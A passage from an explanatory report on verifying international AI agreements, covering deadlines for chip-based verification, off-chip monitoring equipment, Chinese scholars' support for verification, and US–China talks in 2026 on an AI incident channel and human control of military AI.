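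Ansari warns that this could be too late, because hardware rules are easiest to impose while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips. That period ends around 2032 in Ansari's pessimistic scenario and around 2036 in the optimistic one. In the pessimistic scenario, even the fastest schedule would finish slightly too late. The dates are rough, and the experts Ansari cites disagree about China's progress. Some think its chip manufacturing is generations behind in important areas, while others think its newest chips are close to recent Western designs.

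The deadline matters less for an agreement with China than for rules that the United States and its partners impose alone. China would have to consent to a treaty in any case, and could then require the agreed functions in its own chips. But a wider spread of factories would make new chips harder to track.

Off-chip equipment might be ready sooner. Harack and colleagues estimated in 2025 that it might take as little as several months of focused work. The network device that Cankaya and colleagues proposed is still only a design. Because the estimate assumed a concentrated effort, slow progress without one doesn't disprove it, but it does mean that states could not count on having the equipment within months of signing.

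### Chinese positions and the talks so far

Prominent Chinese scholars have supported work on verification. Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University joined Western researchers including Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton in a 2024 statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Harack and colleagues cite the statement as evidence that academics from different countries see a particular need for AI verification. The scholars did not speak for their government, but their support shows that interest in verification extends beyond the West.

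The Chinese regulator's complaint about the H20 suggests that Beijing would want to know exactly what any foreign verification function could do. American officials would probably ask the same about functions in Huawei's chips. The complaint was not a response to a treaty proposal, though, and a reciprocal system would also let Chinese inspectors examine American chips.

The US and Chinese governments have begun to discuss AI risks. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). The Chinese statement was one page long and gave few details. Stan (2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*) described the planned talks as covering both risks and benefits. President Xi said that AI must develop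 under human control (*China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’*, 2026).

An incident channel lets governments warn each other quickly, but it doesn't require them to prove anything about their training. In November, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how this would work. The agreement would also be very difficult to verify. Harack and colleagues expect that even after five years of serious effort, states would have only a limited ability to verify rules on AI-enabled weapons.
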